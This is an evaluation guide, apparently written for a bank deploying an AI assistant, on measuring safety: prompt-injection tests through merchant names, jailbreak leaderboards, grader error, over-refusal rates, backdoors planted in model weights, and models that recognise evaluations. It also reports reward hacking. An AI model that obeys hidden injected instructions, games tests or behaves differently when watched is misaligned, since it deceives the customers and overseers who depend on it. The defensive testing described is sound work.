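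The bank can set the pass mark by working out how many customers a given error rate would mislead. If customers ask 10,000 questions about fees each month, an error rate of 1% would mislead about 100 people. If the bank would accept only ten, the pass mark is an error rate of 0.1%. The assistant would have to answer about 3,000 different questions without an error to give reasonable confidence that it meets that mark, so 350 questions are far too few. The bank could write more questions, or reduce the harm from each error by showing the relevant line of the fee schedule beside the answer.

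#### Prompt injection

Instructions can reach the assistant in what the customer types or in the merchants' names it reads in the list of transactions. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) calls an attack through the second route *indirect* prompt injection.

The bank should define failure by its effects. The assistant fails if it opens a dispute that the customer didn't confirm, reveals another customer's transactions, or states a false fee because it followed a hidden instruction.

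Salbego describes a method, used on 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. The bank can apply it by inventing pairs of accounts that are identical except that one has an instruction hidden in a merchant's name. A simulated customer then asks the assistant the same ordinary question about each account. If the assistant opens a dispute the customer hasn't confirmed on both accounts, it has a fault, but the hidden instruction didn't cause it. Card records usually limit merchants' names to about 25 characters, so the testers should keep to that limit and also test instructions spread over several transactions. A separate set of tests covers instructions in the customer's own messages.

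The conversations run for up to ten messages on a copy of the bank's systems, and the testers get 15 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Outside specialists write some of the attacks, because the people who built the assistant tend to think of ones they have already blocked.

For disputes, ordinary code checks the database after each conversation for a dispute without a recorded confirmation. It doesn't rely on what the assistant told the customer, since the assistant could wrongly say that it had done nothing. Code can also check whether the reply contains the transactions invented for another customer. Only the false fees need a judge model.

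The metric is the share of scenarios in which any of the 15 tries succeeds. For unconfirmed disputes, the pass mark should be zero. This is realistic because the app can require the customer to tap a button before ordinary software opens the dispute. A single failure would mean that this control is broken. The bank also runs 40 harmless conversations in which a customer wants a dispute and confirms it, to check that the assistant still does its job.

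### Risks that no set of prompts can test

According to Cassagnol and Hind, the risks that IBM's questionnaires identify include uncertain data provenance, a lack of transparency about training data, and restrictions on how the model may be used. The engine has no test for these three, and more prompts wouldn't help because the risks aren't about what the model writes.

| Risk | Why prompts can't settle it | Evidence to use instead |
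|---|---|---|
| Missing records of the training data | A model's account of its own training data may be invented | The developer's documentation, or written answers to specific questions |
| Altered model file | A hidden change may have no effect until a trigger appears | The publisher's signature and a record of the download |
| Restrictive licence | The terms are in a legal document | A lawyer's review of the licence for this use |
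| Prohibited supplier | Ownership doesn't show in the output | Checks on the developer and on any model it built upon |
| Unclear accountability | The problem is in the organisation | A named owner with written authority to switch the application off |

Help Net Security reports that, in an experiment, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. A model file can also do damage before anyone sends the model a prompt. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file.

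A model's licence can cause problems long after testing ends. Cisco warns that *copyleft* licences, which can require people to share what they build under the same terms, may also affect applications that depend on the model. A bank would want to know this before fine-tuning such a model on its own material.

Documents are weaker evidence than they look because the developer usually writes them. NVIDIA acknowledges that the details in model cards, the standard document, are often out of date by the time a model ships. The bank should check that the card describes the exact version it downloaded and treat a blank field as an unanswered question. If the developer won't say what the training data contained, the bank can record the gap as an open risk, limit what it uses the model for, or choose another model.

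A few risks need to be checked by inspection. IBM's atlas includes non-disclosure, which Bagehorn and colleagues define as content that isn't clearly disclosed as AI-generated. Somebody can check for this by opening the bank's app and looking for a disclosure notice.

The bank needs to rehearse who is accountable as well as document it. In a drill on a Saturday night, it could tell its on-call engineer that the assistant is quoting the wrong fee to every customer, and time how long the engineer takes to reach someone with the authority to turn it off. If the engineer first has to ask who that is, naming the person in a document wasn't enough.

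## How are test results scored, and how much does a score show?

After its tests, the bank has to turn hundreds of graded conversations into scores that a risk committee can compare with the pass marks. The same conversations can produce very different scores, depending on what the bank counts as a failure and how many tries it gives an attacker.

### Attack success rate

The usual score for an adversarial test is the *attack success rate*, the number of attacks that worked divided by the number tried. If 3 of 100 crafted messages make the assistant open a dispute that the customer hasn't confirmed, the rate is 3%.

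The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in indirect prompt injection. An attack counted only if the model did the harmful thing and its reply met a further condition, such as giving the user no hint of what had happened. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Counting every harmful action would probably have given a higher rate. The bank should count every unconfirmed dispute, whether or not the assistant mentions it to the customer.

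In a contest the year before, Gray Swan recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The two contests used different models and different tasks, so comparing their success rates doesn't show how much models improved in between.

An average failure rate of 3% could mean that every scenario fails occasionally, or that one scenario fails nearly every time. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, recommends looking at results task by task as well as in total. If the task results show that all the bank's failures come from instructions hidden in merchants' names, its engineers know what to fix.

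### How precise is a rate from 100 prompts?

Another 100 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. A *confidence interval* is a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice when failures are rare:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows what the formula gives for some results the bank might get.

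| Failures | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 3 of 100 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.4% |

A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the assistant's true failure rate were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. A handy shortcut, the *rule of three*, puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of tests when there are no failures. (The Wilson limit is a little higher because it defines the 95% differently.)

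The bank planned 40 prompt injection scenarios, and the app passes only if none of them leads to an unconfirmed dispute. Even if the app passes, 40 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent on statistics alone. The bank can rely more on the app's confirmation button than on the test result, and the test mostly checks that the button works.

Small tests are also poor at comparing versions. If one version fails 3 of 100 prompts and the next fails 6, chance could easily explain the difference. Cisco suggests holding back a version that gets three percentage points worse, but detecting a change that small requires a much larger test. The bank would need roughly 750 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the failure rate from 3% to 6%.

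Running the same prompts again doesn't fully solve this. iAfrica reports Gray Swan's results for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so the figure presumably averages several runs of each scenario. More runs give a more exact rate for those 25 scenarios, but they don't measure how the model behaves in others. For the same reason, asking the bank's 350 fee questions three times each is not equivalent to asking 1,050 different questions.

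The interval covers only the uncertainty from testing a random sample of prompts. It doesn't account for grading mistakes or for attackers who are cleverer than the people who wrote the prompts.

### When an attacker keeps trying

At 3% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁵, or about 37%. Over 15 attempts, the interval for 3 failures in 100 widens to between about 14% and 74%.

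Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next, as with rolls of a die. Attacks may not be independent, because attackers learn from their failures and because the same message may keep giving the same result. Suppose the bank's three failures came from three messages that always work, while the other 97 never do. Somebody who picks one of the hundred messages at random and sends it 15 times has a 3% chance of success, because repeating it changes nothing. With 15 different messages, the chance is 39%, and somebody who has seen a working message on a forum needs only one try.

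That last case is realistic because CAISI found, in data from Gray Swan's contest, that attacks that beat the most resistant models tend to work on weaker ones too. An attacker may therefore send the bank's assistant a message that has already beaten a better-defended model.

Gray Swan's prompt injection score directly measures whether an attack succeeds within 15 attempts, so it doesn't need to assume that attempts are independent. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 94.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scores 2.3%, a ratio of about 40. If the attempts were independent, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 17% and 0.16% per attempt, a ratio of more than 100. Allowing more attempts makes a test more realistic, but it also pushes the scores of all the weaker models towards 100%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

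Two published rates are comparable only if the tests allowed the same number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on a different test. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer comparing the published numbers would learn very little about which model was safer.

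### Over-refusal, and how FORTRESS measures both errors

An attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate. Scale AI's Fortress benchmark pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones and reports one score for complying with the harmful prompts and another for refusing the harmless ones.

The marking guide for each adversarial prompt has four to seven yes/no questions about whether the reply contains particular harmful information. Three judge models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. A reply's harm score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the Average Risk Score is the average harm score over all the adversarial prompts. A separate, smaller model checks whether the tested model refused the harmless prompts paired with the adversarial ones.

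The Average Risk Score differs from an attack success rate, although both are percentages. A model that always gives away 40% of the harmful details would score 40, and so would one that gives full instructions 40% of the time and refuses otherwise. The second model is probably more dangerous, since an attacker only has to ask it a few times to get full instructions.

Scale AI published these results for some older models. Lower is better in both columns.

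| Model | Average Risk Score | Over-Refusal Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the five models but refused about one in five harmless requests, which would frustrate a bank's customers. GPT-4.1 had a higher risk score than Claude 4 Opus and also refused more harmless requests, so a model can be safer without refusing more of them.

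Scale AI also reports a margin of error for each risk score, typically two or three points, and gives models with close scores the same rank. In a later version of the ranking, eight models with scores from 14.8 to 17.0 share eighth place. This is better practice than ranking one model above another because of a tenth of a point.

### Composite scores and the Safety Index

A *composite score* combines several results into one number. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a new and prominent example, combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with Artificial Analysis' own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 1 December 2026). The index covered 56 models at launch.

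The index uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. The first share gets more weight because the harms are so serious.

The choice of weights can decide which model comes first. Suppose we subtract Fortress's risk and over-refusal scores from 100, so that higher is better, and average them. With equal weights, o3 gets 88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 83. With 90% of the weight on risk, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads 86 to 85. These weights are invented for illustration, and Artificial Analysis combines different measures, but rankings based on any weighted mean can depend on the weights. Over-refusal matters more to the bank than it does in a ranking built around weapons and child abuse, so the bank should look at risk and over-refusal separately.

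#### What the index leaves out

Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The first version covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. It also omits data privacy because the right response depends on context. For example, a bank employee may read a customer's transactions aloud to that customer, but not to the customer's brother.

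This is a sensible place to start, since graders are more likely to agree on such cases. But the bank's rule table selected false answers, disclosure of personal data, prompt injection and unequal treatment of customers, and the index measures none of them directly. AA-Safety-Adversarial tests how a model responds to users who try to get harmful content, which is different from prompt injection through an instruction hidden in a merchant's name. A high score mainly helps the bank choose between models that are otherwise equally good.

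Test conditions also differ between types of model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which reflects how a determined person could misuse each one. But a proprietary model's score may include the effect of its provider's filters, while an open-weight model's score excludes any filters that a deployer would add.

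#### Do five tests measure five things?

Several evaluations can measure much the same thing, so together they may provide much less information than their number suggests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses patterns of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the hidden traits of the test-taker. They report that the benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, and that interpretable factors, including truthfulness and how strictly a model refuses requests, underlie the results. If three tests in a composite score all measure strictness, the score counts strictness three times.

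They also warn that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. That would inflate every score in a composite, so agreement between the scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

Averages can mislead even when the tests measure different things. In Gray Swan's December results, Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for reward hacking. Someone choosing a model to read untrusted email cares mostly about the prompt injection ranking, and averaging the two would make it harder to see.

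### Grades against reference models

Few executives know whether an attack success rate of 2% is good. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, instead grades systems on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025). The grade rates how well a system resists prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate, privacy and bad specialist advice. The benchmark sets grades by comparing systems with reference models, so a grade mostly reflects how a system performs relative to others available at the time.

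A relative grade is easy to understand, but its meaning changes when the reference models do. Suppose the reference models give unsafe answers to 2% of prompts one year, and their replacements to 0.5% the next. A system that stays at 1% would go from half the reference rate to double it, even though its customers would notice no difference. A bank also can't use a grade of "Good" to estimate how many customers the system would mislead. Ghosh and colleagues also list uncertainty about the automated evaluator and the restriction to single messages as limits.

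MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaking. Its main measure, described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, is the "Resilience Gap", the drop in a model's safety when it is under attack. The gap needs to appear beside the starting score. In a hypothetical example, a model that falls from 99% safe to 89% has a gap of 10 points, and one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5, but the first is much safer both with and without an attack.

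### The cost of finding a working attack

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, scores a model's resistance to attack in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading proprietary models in July on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, such as personas, unusual encodings and documents with gaps for the model to fill. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced attacker designed another 500. They first tested each attack on 8 harmful requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and the attacks that passed this second round were tested on the full set of 72. They call an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it works on at least 75% of the full set.

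| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random attacks worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks, although both sets used the same building blocks. An attack success rate therefore depends as much on who wrote the attacks as on how good the model is. The comparison between models is more reliable, because all four were tested with the same attacks.

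#### How firm are the dollar figures?

The average cost is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a sensible attacker would pay to find just one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

The result is increased if the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. The imagined attacker tests each candidate attack on 8 requests and runs a longer check of about 100 requests only if at least half succeed.

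The price depends heavily on the method. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, apparently the simple average. The estimate is $206 for a sensible attacker and $954 for one who skips the quick screening. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

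For the two models where no candidate worked, the paper uses the rule of three to calculate a lower limit on cost of "more than $14,200", which in effect assumes that about three candidates worked. It reports the same limit for every combination of model and domain where nothing worked, including Grok 4.5 on biology. The formula includes each model's price per attempt, so the figure is best read as a rough lower limit for all of them.

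The launch article also claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested", but the full report doesn't support this. A jailbreak counts towards the $58 if it is universal in at least one domain, and neither the random nor the expert search found a universal jailbreak for biology.

These are the costs for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so a skilled person might get past the stronger models' safeguards for less. Still, cost is a useful measure for a bank because the bank can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. Few criminals would spend $5,000 to open one card dispute that bank staff will investigate anyway, but more might if the assistant could issue refunds.

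### How often is the grader wrong?

All these scores depend on a judgment of whether each attack worked. In FAR.AI's test, a small OpenAI model graded each reply on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed all three checks. Timm and colleagues compared the grader with human labels on 600 replies, and the two agreed 89% of the time. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

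Such errors make low failure rates look higher and high failure rates look lower. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test conversations are real failures. With those error rates, the grader would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 23 harmless conversations. The reported rate would be 3% instead of 1%, and roughly three out of four flagged conversations would be false alarms. If 400 of the 1,000 were real failures, the reported rate would be about 32% instead of 40%.

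Human labels can also be wrong. FAR.AI's staff re-examined all 84 cases where the grader and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and reversed the human label in 18. They didn't recheck the cases where the two had agreed, so any mistakes that both made are still in the data, and the true error rates could be somewhat higher.

A grader that gives the same result twice isn't necessarily accurate. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart. The agreement between the two sets of totals was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and no exam's grade changed. But the model's scores matched each other more closely than they matched the human grader's. A judge model that misreads the bank's fee schedule will probably misread it the same way every time.

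The bank planned to have staff check 100 of the judge model's decisions on fee answers. If only 1% of answers are false, a random sample of 100 will contain about one, far too few to measure how many the judge misses. Staff should instead check every answer that the judge flags. They should also write perhaps 50 false answers, mix them with the real ones, and count how many the judge catches.

### Right once or right every time

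Most benchmarks ask each question once and report the share of correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how models do when they have to be right consistently. Its 544 questions come in families of four closely related versions and are easy for people. One example is counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team tested 18 models and calculated three scores, shown here for the best five.

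| What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| The model is right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| It is right at least once within a family | 100% |
| It is right every time within a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8% |

Much of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all four of four independent questions correctly only about 89% of the time. The gap was far larger for weaker models. The least consistent of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded at least once in nearly every family, but was right every time in only 18.6% of them. A tester who kept only its best answer from several tries would have thought it almost perfect.

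These percentages aren't error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly by how surprising it would be if a leading model failed them. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the gap might be smaller for the bank assistant, which works only with text.

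The bank asks each fee question three times, so it can measure the gap between the share of answers that are false and the share of questions that sometimes produce a false answer. Suppose the assistant answers 340 of the 350 questions correctly every time and gets each of the other ten wrong once. Then 10 of 1,050 answers are false, or about 1%, but those ten questions are nearly 3% of the total. The bank can use the 1% to estimate how many customers would be misled, but only if its test questions resemble what customers ask. Its engineers need the list of ten questions, and a single run would probably have caught only three or four of them.

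## Do results for a model hold for the application built on it?

Results for a model don't reliably hold for the application built on it. An application can be much safer than its model if ordinary software blocks actions that the model attempts, or much less safe if it gives the model documents and tools that the model didn't have in the test. Most published safety scores describe a model on its own or in some standard setting. A bank that applies such a score to its own assistant is assuming that the software, documents and tools it added don't change the result.

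### How each part changes the risk

This table shows how each part of the bank assistant could make a harm more or less likely than with the model alone.

| Part | How it could lower a risk | How it could raise a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They limit the assistant to questions about the bank's products | An order to be as helpful as possible makes it agree with a customer's mistake |
| Retrieved documents | The current fee schedule replaces the model's guesses | A fraud-prevention manual explains how criminals copy cards |
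| Tools | A lookup tied to the customer's login can't return anyone else's payments | A dispute tool turns a wrong sentence into a wrong action |
| Filters | They stop abuse before the customer sees it | They block a customer who is describing a fraud |
| Languages | The bank offers only the languages it has tested | A customer writes in Spanish, but the safety tests were in English |
| Users | Logged-in customers are easier to trace than anonymous visitors | Many customers can't tell that a fee is wrong |

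What counts as harm also depends on who uses the application. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) point out in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that the dangerous information an application can reasonably give a trained intelligence officer is very different from what it can give a schoolchild.

### Retrieved documents

The bank assistant uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), meaning it searches a set of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the model's prompt. This usually reduces false answers and seems unlikely to do harm if the documents are harmless.

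*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that adding retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the retrieved documents are safe. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with documents rated as safe. About 82% of its unsafe answers with retrieval came from safe documents, but nearly 95% of the retrieved documents in the study were safe, and an unsafe document was much more likely to lead to an unsafe answer.

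Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled the documents more tightly. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer, and tested five small open-weight models on 346 of them under four conditions. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer, so a lower rate is safer.

| Model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Related documents without the answer | Random harmless documents |
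|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

When the documents included the answer, the rates rose by between 31 and 67 percentage points. Some of that rise occurred because the documents gave the models answers they didn't know. On a separate set of harmless questions, the same models were right less than 10% of the time without documents and more than 80% of the time with them. So a model may do well on a safety test without documents partly because it doesn't know the answers. But three guard models also judged the replies for harm, and by majority vote all five models were most harmful when the documents included the answer.

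The results for related documents only partly support An and colleagues' findings. Qwen was clearly more harmful with related documents than with none, and Phi slightly more, but the other three models were about as harmful or less so. Asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With related documents, it said that they didn't contain the answer but then gave a list of steps. Differences between the models may explain why the two studies' results differ. Or some of the "safe" documents in the earlier study may have contained useful details, since An and colleagues acknowledge that the guard model Llama Guard is not very accurate on documents.

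Random documents gave the lowest rates, often because the model replied that the information wasn't in the documents. If the bank's documents cover only fees and card terms, its assistant will probably do very well on a test of harmful questions for the same reason, but it may do worse once somebody adds the fraud-prevention manual.

The guard models often disagreed. On questions about financial crime, WildGuard flagged 23% of the replies and ShieldGemma flagged 0.8%. The four policies that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used with ShieldGemma are for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so they mostly don't cover fraud. A bank that used only ShieldGemma as its grader could easily conclude that it had no fraud problem.

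The study tested small models without the extra instructions and filters that a finished product would have, and it tested each only once, so its percentages won't apply to the bank assistant. The study is still good evidence that a model's result without documents doesn't reliably predict its behaviour with them.

### Tools and instructions

Snyk tests each model in four standard applications and scores its risk from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra scored 152 as a chatbot without tools, 108 as a personal assistant, 100 as a coding agent and 91 as a human resources agent. These scores don't show that tools make a model safer, because the four applications face different attacks. Snyk calculates the overall score by type of risk, not by averaging the applications. For this model the overall score is 83, which is lower than all four, so a buyer who saw only that score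 would think the model safer than it was in any of the applications.

Whether the human resources agent can leak salaries depends on the design of its salary lookup as well as on the model. The lookup returns the record of any employee the model requests, and the only safeguard is a written instruction not to reveal other people's pay. Snyk built it this way to measure whether the model follows that instruction. If the lookup checked the user's identity before returning a record, the same model couldn't leak anyone else's salary through it, however badly it followed instructions.

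### Singapore's pilot with real applications

The experiments above used applications that researchers built for testing. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test real ones. It paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that the pilot covered ten industries.

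In AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound) and be live or intended to go live. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and they had to test the application itself, not just its underlying model. Checking the organisation's paperwork did not count as testing.

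The foundation says applications need their own tests because their contexts differ and they are complex. A healthcare application may have to meet a much stricter standard for false answers than an internal helpdesk, and the existing databases and business systems an application uses can fail in ways unrelated to the model.

The organisers published their findings on 29 May 2025. Participants had found it hard to narrow general risks down to tests for a specific situation, and TechNode Global reports a recommendation to involve subject experts throughout an application's life. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that people were also essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For the bank, someone who handles card disputes should therefore help write the test and interpret the failures.

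The pilot was meant to collect practical experience, not to be a controlled experiment. Its findings are therefore useful advice on how to test an application, but a bank can't use them to estimate how much an application's score is likely to differ from its model's.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a voluntary starter kit for testing applications, which then covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. These match three of the bank's four risks quite well, but leave out unequal treatment of customers. The foundation also planned to continue the collaboration in another form, perhaps as an "assurance clinic", and the first members of the next group had already joined.

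### Tests fitted to one country

An organisation that can't test every application can at least test models in conditions closer to its own. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, from the Singapore government's technology agency, covered 79 models and eight safety filters by August 2026. It has three tests:

- **Refusing harmful requests.** The test uses 50 adversarial prompts, drawn partly from web forums in Singlish, the local variety of English. The model acts as a general assistant, a physics tutor, a careers adviser or a writer of job descriptions. In the last role, users ask for advertisements that break Singapore's guidelines on fair employment.
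- **Admitting ignorance.** GovTech took 331 questions and answers from four government policy documents, removed the answer to each question from the material given to the model, and checked whether the model said it didn't know.
- **Treating people alike.** Models write testimonials for 3,520 invented students. The profiles are identical except for names that suggest a gender and one of four ethnic groups. Software then compares the tone, formality and adjectives.

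The models refused 87% of harmful requests on average but scored only 58% for admitting ignorance, and a model that did well on one test did not always do well on the other. One model refused 89% of harmful requests but scored 24% for admitting ignorance, while another refused only 76% and scored 69%. The bank should care more about whether a model admits ignorance, since a customer is much more likely to ask about a fee that isn't in the documents than for a weapon.

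However, every question in the second test lacks an answer, so a model that always said "I don't know" would apparently do very well. On the refusal test, the top and bottom thirds of models differ by only about four percentage points, which chance could explain with so few prompts. Although GovTech gives the models local instructions and documents, it is still testing models rather than applications. The benchmark could help a Singaporean ministry shortlist models, but the ministry would still have to test the application it builds.

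### When someone has altered the weights

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that changing the model itself, by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it, can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals because it adjusts some of the same parameters that make the model refuse harmful requests. If the new examples only show helpful answers to customers, nothing in the training preserves the refusals. Merging combines the parameters of two models, one of which may have had little safety training. Compression often stores each parameter less precisely, and the rounding errors may barely affect answers to common questions but make the model comply with a borderline request it would previously have refused.

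A team that changes a model may not notice that it has become less safe, because the team usually tests the ability it wanted to improve. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of correct answers about fees from 94% to 96%, but also raises the attack success rate from 5% to 20%. A team that tested only the answers about fees would report an improvement.

The size of the loss depends on the model, the method and the examples, so the bank has to measure the loss on its own copy. It should run the same adversarial and harmless prompts on the original and altered versions, with the same settings. If the bank compresses the model last, it should test the compressed version, since customers will use that one.

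Deliberate changes are harder to find. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor in a built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. An ordinary comparison of test scores would probably miss it, because most prompts wouldn't trigger it.

### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", arguing that testing can establish how a file behaves but not what it is.

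A cryptographic signature solves part of the problem by letting the bank check that its copy of the model matches the one the publisher signed. The publisher runs the model file through a function that produces a short code, called a *hash*, and signs the hash with a secret key. The bank calculates the hash of its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches it. If even one parameter has changed, the hash is different and the check fails.

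A valid signature is good evidence that the file is the one the key's owner signed, but not that the model is safe, the training data were clean or the publisher is honest. The security company F5 notes that open-weight models come with no guarantee about the integrity of the training process. A publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign any file.

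The publisher's signature also stops matching when the bank itself fine-tunes or compresses the model. The bank should then sign its own version, record which original it came from, and check the signature again whenever a server loads the file. Otherwise it can't show that the model it tested is the one its customers are using.

### Comparing the weights

Many models have no signature, and their documentation may be false. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* notes that a model card may describe a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit is designed to detect from the files whether two models have a common origin.

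The kit first compares the models' configurations, which describe their structure. If these are identical, it classes the models as related. This shortcut seems risky, because two teams can train the same structure independently. If the configurations don't settle the matter, the kit compares five features of the weights:

1. How the model's *embeddings* (the lists of numbers that represent pieces of words) are arranged relative to each other.
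2. How large those embeddings are, which reflects how often words appeared in training.
3. The small layers that keep numbers within a workable range, which change little in fine-tuning.
4. How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
5. The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers. Independently trained models show almost no correlation here.

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or above as a match. The score excludes how each model splits text into pieces, because unrelated models often share that method.

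Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. The published precision and recall imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers with half the width.

These are good results for finding a model's ancestry, but a match doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the file. The kit is designed to recognise a model after fine-tuning, so it should also match a copy that someone has fine-tuned to plant a backdoor. The bank could still use it to check a supplier's claim about which model a product is based on, or to find out whether a restrictive licence might apply. Cisco's initial database covers only about 150 base models, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models.

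### When a model recognises a test

Even when the right model is tested in the right application, it may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

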